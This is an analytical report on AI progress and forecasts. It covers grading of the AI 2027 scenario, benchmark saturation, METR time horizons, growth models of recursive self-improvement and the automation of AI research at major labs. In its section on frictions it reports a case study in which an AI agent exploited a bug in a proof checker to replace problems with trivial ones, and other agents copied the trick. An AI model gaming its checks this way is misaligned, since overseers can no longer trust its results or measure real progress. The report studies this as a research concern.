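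In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published a more ambitious forecast, *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It is therefore fairer to compare the pace of actual progress with the story's than to wait until the end of 2027 and mark the story right or wrong.

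In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its AI 2027 scenario against what had happened so far. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 20 months of progress in the scenario would take about 31 months in reality. Results varied a lot between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. In the scenario, the best system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The race between companies was also closer than predicted, with the leading American developer at most two months ahead rather than three to nine.

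The 65% depends partly on how the team averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the team averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and used 75% for their own calculations. They had dropped some older predictions from the evaluation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 that had done badly, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up. They also listed some clear misses. Contrary to the story, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the survey results they used to track public interest in AI had not changed.

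By November the same people thought their forecast had been too slow on the measure most important to their story. METR had studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which was five months ahead of their story. In August they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

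These count as misses only if METR's estimate is right. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and the low end is about the same as the top of Greenblatt's range. The estimate also covers only one company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record so far. A 2026 forum post, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

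### How fast scores have risen

AI systems now saturate benchmarks in months instead of years. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level math problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the level saturated. Epoch corrected the test between the two scores, but the corrections can't explain such a large rise.

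The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the best systems scored only a few per cent when it appeared in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% eleven months later. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

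Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, using two different harnesses (the software that passes the game to the model and manages its notes). The 62.7% came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. The 99.9% came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Both results are real, but only the 62.7% can be fairly compared with earlier models' scores.

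Saturated tests can't measure a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes this point about older benchmarks, whose scores researchers couldn't join into a single line because each test measured something different. METR's time horizons were meant to solve this problem. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

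Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, meaning it succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on a six-hour task and 4 to 1, an 80% chance, on a three-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours, and it fails one in five tasks of that length even though its headline figure is 12 hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% horizons as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months.

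The last of these figures is very uncertain, because Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which means horizons doubled about every eight months after GPT-5 at the low end and about every six weeks at the high end. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in November that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

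The Forecasting Research Institute asked a more recent panel of experts about the 80% horizon. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Nobody can score the forecast until January, but if the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it passed 3.4 hours about three weeks after the May measurement.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did, so that new tests can replace saturated ones. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on it, o1 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. The 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra took 13 months, so on this measure the frontier has advanced steadily since 2024. Lifland and colleagues observe that revenue has grown tenfold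 for every 15 points, so a steady rise in the index can still accompany very rapid growth in revenue.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and METR found a different pattern there. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's data included three models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that with only public models, one could argue that scores jumped once in early 2026 and the underlying rate didn't change. The best evidence that progress has sped up since 2025 is also the hardest to check, because outsiders can't test the unreleased models and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence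 METR found most informative.

### Faulty tests and easy tasks

A flawed test can understate or overstate what a system can do. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 84%, unless it had learned what the faulty checks accepted.

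The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey expected a score of 88% on this benchmark by the end of 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of that year. Both forecasts count as too fast, but a model could hardly have reached either score legitimately, because OpenAI puts the share of faulty problems at 16% or more. When Epoch AI reviewed the survey, it doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%.

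The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. The June 2026 correction to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, so the close match between forecast and result at the end of 2025 was partly luck.

Faulty test questions can be fixed, but it is harder to fix the way researchers choose what to test. They need tasks with answers that a computer can mark, and they have little use for a test on which every system scores zero for ten years. They do sometimes release very hard tests. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any system. But MATH still had short, definite answers, which reinforcement learning needs. AI therefore improves fastest on the kind of task that makes a convenient benchmark, and a forecaster who watches only benchmarks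 will see only the areas where progress is fastest.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to time horizons because METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and seldom require careful use of a limited resource or have penalties for mistakes. METR acknowledges most of these limitations. Witkin adds that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to using human working time as a measure of difficulty at all, and to requiring a system to succeed only half the time.

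These criticisms cast more doubt on the length of the horizons than on how fast they are growing. If METR's testers took three times as long as people who knew the software well, every horizon should be a third as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be misleading only if models were improving more slowly on messy work than on tidy tasks. That is quite possible, and results on METR's tasks can't rule it out.

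Evidence on whether AI speeds up real work is mixed. In a randomised trial with tools from early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In later work, METR found that AI made programmers 4% to 20% faster, but it thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Tools have since become much better, so neither result describes the present. But the results do show that AI can score highly on tests while adding little to real work. Around 2018, language models similarly beat people on a reading test but, as Second Thoughts points out, were still useless for most tasks.

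A new model with better scores isn't always more useful than the one before it. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and found it more intelligent than before but worse in many practical ways, so he kept using an older Claude model for most things. He is only one user, though a very attentive one. Revenue is the best evidence that better scores do bring more usefulness, since customers were paying almost twice as much at the end of 2025 as enthusiastic forecasters had expected.

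### Whether the errors lean one way

Steinhardt's first contest, the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey produced 13 forecasts of how AI would perform on tests. Nine underestimated progress, two were about right and two overestimated it. One of the two overestimates was for SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the test partly explain that error. The forecasts clearly tended to underestimate AI, though the errors have become smaller since 2022.

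Predictions about whole jobs tend to err in the other direction. Simon, Hinton, Ford and Musk all expected machines to take over human work much sooner than they did. Counting such predictions would tell us little, because famous predictions, like famous research programmes, are not a random sample. But unlike the test forecasts, each concerned a complete job, including its rare cases, legal responsibilities and dealings with other people, and each followed impressive early results that made the whole job seem close to being automated.

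A forecast of superintelligence is closer to the second kind of prediction, because under most definitions superintelligence has to be better than people at nearly everything, including work that nobody has turned into a test. The fact that AI has passed tests earlier than forecast is therefore a reason to expect it to pass the next one early, but a much weaker reason to expect superintelligence early.

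AI passing tests earlier than forecast is only weak evidence that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that these methods will lead to superintelligence within 20 years, and a 70% chance that they will never get beyond tasks with checkable answers. This person thinks AI would have a 90% chance of passing the tests of 2021 to 2026 early in the first case, and a 70% chance in the second. By Bayes' rule, the early results raise the chance of superintelligence by only six points, to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7), or about 36%. A larger change would require evidence that is much more likely in the first case than in the second, such as rapid improvement at managing people or running experiments that take months.

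An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be better evidence than any benchmark score, because mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1859 and there was no existing solution to leak. However, the evidence would still come from mathematics, where a computer can check every line of a proof.

So far, accuracy in forecasting test results has also seemed a poor guide to accuracy about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo all workers by 2030 forecast the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, can expect similar test scores and still put AGI decades apart, because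 Erdil thinks the scores are much weaker evidence of how close it is than Lifland does.

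## From human-level AI to superintelligence

Even if a forecast of AGI is correct, superintelligence may not follow. People who argue from money and talent seldom defend this step, and treat it as obvious that a company that reached human-level AI would keep going. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is already better than any person, so it doesn't explain how developers would get to that machine from one that is only as good as a person. It also doesn't account for the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

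### Whether intelligence far above the human level is possible

The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show whether anything much more intelligent is possible. The most direct evidence for higher levels comes from games. Chess and Go programs beat the best players by a wide margin, so people were far from the best possible level of play in those games. In some other tasks, people already perform as well as possible. A superintelligence could only draw with a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, and it couldn't pick lottery numbers better than anyone else. Most work that people care about lies somewhere in between, and nobody knows how much better a machine could be than, for example, today's best hospital manager.

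Genewein and colleagues base their case on the advantages of digital hardware. Anyone can copy a program exactly, including its memories. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and training a second takes just as long, but once there was one AI surgeon, a hospital could have a thousand more as soon as it had the computers to run them. More chips also let a program think faster or consider more possibilities at once, and today's language models can already read several books in seconds. A program's working memory can be far larger than a person's. Copies can also pool what they learn. If they are identical, they can even average the changes training makes to their parameters, so each copy benefits from all the others' experience.

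All these advantages grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. That condition matters because copying and speed would turn one competent worker into a huge, fast and well-informed workforce, but wouldn't necessarily produce ideas that no person could have. Producing such ideas is closer to what Bostrom meant by quality superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by results, so a large enough workforce could meet their definition without such ideas.

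Digital AI may also have disadvantages. It may need more energy than analogue hardware to do the same work. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep concepts because they communicate so slowly, and that machines without this restriction may never need to form them. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information and a maximum speed for computation, and construction takes time and materials however intelligent the builder is.

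These limits rule out little. No computer will play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching too many positions, but chess programs can beat every human player without playing perfectly. For many problems, we can only find out how good an approximate solution can be by looking for one, so we can't determine from theory whether a superintelligence would cure ageing.

### Four routes and seven frictions

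Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents and recursive self-improvement. Developers could pursue all four at once, and progress on one may help the others.

Scaling means using more compute, more data and larger models with much the same methods. Today's models plateau fairly soon when given longer to think, so scaling has limits. But it might be enough to produce superintelligence even if no single model became cleverer. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before, would not amount to superintelligence. They think the main question for this route is whether money, chips and energy can keep growing for long enough.

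A new paradigm would replace current methods, for example with chips that imitate neurons or with models that learn by reinforcement from the start. Nobody can forecast a change like that. Developers will probably look harder for one if scaling stops working.

Groups of AGI agents could achieve what no single agent could, much as research institutes achieve what no single researcher could. They might need less bureaucracy than human organizations, because an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, estimate that the number of AI systems developers can run could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that could at first run only one copy of an AGI could run 20,000 in about three years. But human teams benefit from having members who know different things, and copies of one AGI would share the same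 blind spots. Whether identical models gain much from working together is an open question.

Recursive self-improvement could happen in several ways. AI systems can write better code or design better chips for their successors. They can produce better training data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. A group of agents can also divide up its work and use the resources this saves to grow and specialise further. Human progress over the last few thousand years came mostly from accumulated knowledge and the division of labour, because people couldn't redesign their own brains. AI systems don't have this restriction, since their code is easy to edit.

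The paper gives a single list of seven frictions for all four routes, so the last column of this table is a judgement about where each friction would hinder progress most.

| Friction | What might counter it | Route it would slow most |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good new data | Simulations, data generated by AI, methods that need less data | Scaling |
| Costs and resource needs grow too fast | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency | Scaling |
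| Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with help from weaker AI | Scaling |
| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers | Recursive self-improvement |
| Models can't form new concepts (the abstraction barrier) | Learning by interaction, large collectives | Recursive self-improvement |
| Nobody can measure general ability above the human level quickly and reliably | Automated tests, AI assistance for human judges | Recursive self-improvement |
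| Governments or developers slow the work down | Competition between companies and countries | All four |

Measurement gets less attention than data or money, but it may be the most awkward of the seven. An automated process improves whatever its tests reward, and people can't easily write tests for abilities they don't have. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents learned the trick and used it too. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating. A self-improvement process with a flaw like this would appear to make rapid progress when it was actually learning to cheat.

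Genewein and colleagues are less worried about research getting harder. The chip industry needed decades to increase its research workforce 18-fold, but a developer with AI researchers could run 18 times as many within weeks, or within hours if it moved chips from other work. This would solve the shortage of researchers, but the additional ones would still have to run experiments.

### A threshold for accelerating growth

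Whether recursive self-improvement speeds up or dies out depends on the research production function, in which algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate θ × R^λ × A^(−β). Here R is research input, λ allows for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting θ absorb the constant, gives

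growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows but never stops. If they are equal, A grows at a steady exponential rate.

If d is λ − β and g is the initial growth rate, the solution is A = (1 − d × g × t)^(−1/d), where t is the time in years and A starts at 1. The table uses λ = 0.8 and an initial growth rate that would triple algorithms' efficiency in a year (g = ln 3, or about 1.1).

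| Years since AI took over the research | Below the threshold (β = 1) | At the threshold (β = 0.8) | Above the threshold (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 220 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

In the last column, A becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. That can't happen, so some limit must make the equation fail before then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for models in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. The claim worth debating is the weaker one they call "self-sustaining acceleration", that AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as people and training compute.

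In the equation, every improvement also helps researchers immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. If developers have to train and test a new model for months before researchers can use it, even a process above the threshold will accelerate slowly at first.

Progress below the threshold can still be enormous. Suppose β is 1, λ is 0.8, and the switch to AI researchers increases research input tenfold overnight. Algorithms would at first improve 6.3 (10^0.8) times as fast as before. Growth would then slow, returning to its old rate after almost four years. By then algorithms would be 10,000 times as efficient as at the switch, compared with 67 times if growth had stayed at the old rate. So even if AI research is below the threshold, superintelligence may not be far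 away.

### A fixed supply of compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their thinking. A simple way to include this is to write research input as

R = L^a × E^(1 − a)

where L is the number of AI researchers, E is the compute available for experiments, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of researchers. If E is fixed and L grows with A, research input grows only as A^a. The exponent in the growth equation becomes aλ − β, so acceleration now requires aλ to be greater than β.

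In the case above the threshold, where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.2 if researchers and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5). Algorithms then become 23 times as efficient in four years, as in the case below the threshold, instead of 38,000 times. Progress would keep accelerating only if a were above 0.75.

This formula assumes that researchers can partly make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully. If they can't do that at all, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are busy, and algorithms become only about nine times as efficient in four years. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well compute and researchers can replace each other are compatible with both outcomes. If small experiments remain informative as frontier models grow, better algorithms will let the same chips run more of them, and a fixed supply of chips will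 limit progress much less.

### Davidson, Thorstad and the ratio of λ to β

With enough compute for experiments, growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate is barely above 1, and its wide interval extends well to either side.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio λ/β by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works if algorithms have been improving at a steady rate, because the growth in research input must then have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been tripling every year, which gives a ratio of 1. With the same growth in research input, the lowest and highest published estimates of algorithmic progress in their review give ratios of 0.37 and 2.1. Nobody can say with much confidence whether AI could accelerate its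 own progress until they know how fast algorithms have been improving.

Davidson is one of the main defenders of the view that, once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. He and Daniel Eth argued in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought that this could happen even without more chips. In 2026 he and three economists, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, published a more general model in which progress in one area speeds up progress in others.

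The philosopher David Thorstad makes the opposite case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that physical resources run out. He adds that decades of exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly steady gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. He thinks the prediction of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't provided evidence to match. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call such growth a strong assumption, and say that growth in natural systems usually levels off long before it approaches infinity.

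Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". But Thorstad's chess example depends on the logarithmic rating scale. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds. His objections are also much stronger against growth that accelerates for decades than against growth that accelerates for a few years, which might be enough to get from AGI to superintelligence. Davidson and his co-authors model what would follow if AI did all the research, but they take their numbers from a period when people did nearly all of it.

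### How much research AI systems did in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much of AI research and development is done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

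These figures are self-reported, and Claude did much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then judged the level of automation. That model could easily overrate how much of the work Claude does. If Anthropic rated February's work in the same way, the increase since then is more trustworthy than the July level itself. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still cited the same figures in mid-October.

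The index measures Claude's share of the work, which doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. Ghaffary therefore gives it too much credit in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by calling it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now take none. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the company would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of the work that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

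Evidence about speed is harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, especially when a machine writes them. Anthropic's staff also said in a survey that an early version of Claude Mythos made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

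In September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. But AI use among OpenAI's researchers has grown sharply. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days, far less than a leading researcher's pay.

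Tests by people outside these companies have been less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two case studies can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that AI can do the engineering for an idea more easily than it can produce a result that experts accept.

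METR based a more tightly defined test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. It then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. METR estimated that a person could have gained about 4% for that money. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions.

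*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly fills a basket from the low branches of an unpicked tree, but finds much less on a tree that people have been picking for years. This would explain how AI can lead many routine tasks inside a company and still add little to a problem that experts have already worked on hard. By the same reasoning, an agent's early progress on a problem is a poor basis for extrapolation, though a more capable agent may arrive every few months.

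### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI had crossed the threshold. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points when algorithmic efficiency doubles. If λ/β is 1, growth will slow unless research effort doubles each time algorithmic efficiency does. A 4.5-point gain must therefore be enough to double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.

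They compare this with the gain so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. If research effort has since quadrupled, as the survey of Anthropic's staff suggests, each point has added about 9% (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

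The conclusion is fragile because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the threshold would be about 9.4% per point, just above the estimated gain. If it grew tenfold, the threshold would be 7.3%, and AI would already have crossed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If research effort doubled evenly over those points, the gain would be about 4% per point, but if the whole increase came in the latest five, it would be about 14% per point, close to the threshold that assumes tripling.

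A second method in the paper is based on what developers spend. In its simplest version, raising an AI researcher's score by one point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of it. The effect on total research effort is that figure multiplied by AI researchers' share of the research budget. For total effort to rise by 15% per point, AI researchers would have to account for about half the budget if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%. Developers haven't published the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with what developers spend on people and experiments. It is rising fast, though. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

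Anthropic had reported earlier in the year that AI had not brought a sustained doubling of its pace. METR's October assessment, which is more independent, found roughly a doubling, although the low end of its range is compatible with Anthropic's finding. But even a solid doubling wouldn't show that AI had crossed the threshold, which depends on how much the next improvement will add to research. AI could double the speed of research this year and still add so little more next year that growth slows.

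Revenue creates another feedback loop, because better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. In Davidson and his co-authors' general model, the strengths of these loops add up. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5, where 6.5 is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e). The revenue loops would have to supply the other 0.44 for the total to reach the threshold of 1. They are slower because turning money into computing power requires building factories, power stations and data centres.

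### Fast progress in only some abilities

A self-sustaining acceleration could end after a few steps. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that stage's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely in AI progress, since AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Better algorithms may also produce their gains only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for past improvements. AI researchers could then accumulate good ideas that developers can't use until they have more chips.

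Which abilities accelerate matters even more for superintelligence. AI research mostly needs programming, mathematics and a sense of which experiments to run. A system could improve very quickly at these, and so keep speeding up the research, while improving slowly at negotiating, nursing or running a government. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The resulting system would be extremely powerful but would fail most definitions of superintelligence. But AI researchers might discover a way for models to learn new work from a few examples while doing it, which would quickly spread the gains to other kinds of work.

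## Why researchers disagree about the date

Current forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2098. The earliest come from people who think AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the latest comes from a survey that asked researchers when machines could take over every occupation. Most of these forecasts are about AGI or AI that can do AI research by itself, and hardly any are about superintelligence. Under the more demanding definitions, superintelligence could still be a long way beyond either.

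### The open forecasts

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. Their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The medians in the three earlier rounds were 2061, 2059 and 2047, so the median wait has fallen from 45 years in the first round to 18 in the fourth.

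In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more recent panel a different question: when would most of the panel's own members agree that AGI exists? The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

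Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus. In early 2022, the median forecast for the first general AI system was in the 2050s. By 2023 it had fallen to the early 2030s, and it has moved little since. In July 2026 the site listed a median of October 2032, and August 2028 for an easier version that it calls "weakly general" AI.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and, unusually, asked about superintelligence itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives some of the answers. The other forecasts in the table come from companies, individuals and small teams. The Decoder reported Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecasts in May. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published theirs in November, and Mowshowitz responded a week later in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. OpenAI's date is a target, and when Altman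 announced it, he said the company might completely fail to meet it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 | Same |
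| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 50% by 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 50% by 2047 | Same |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without human involvement | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 (median) | None |
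| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 (median) | None |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, with no probability |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | Superintelligence | 5.9% say it exists, 20.6% expect it in 6–10 years, 12.7% in more than 25 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
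| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 | None |

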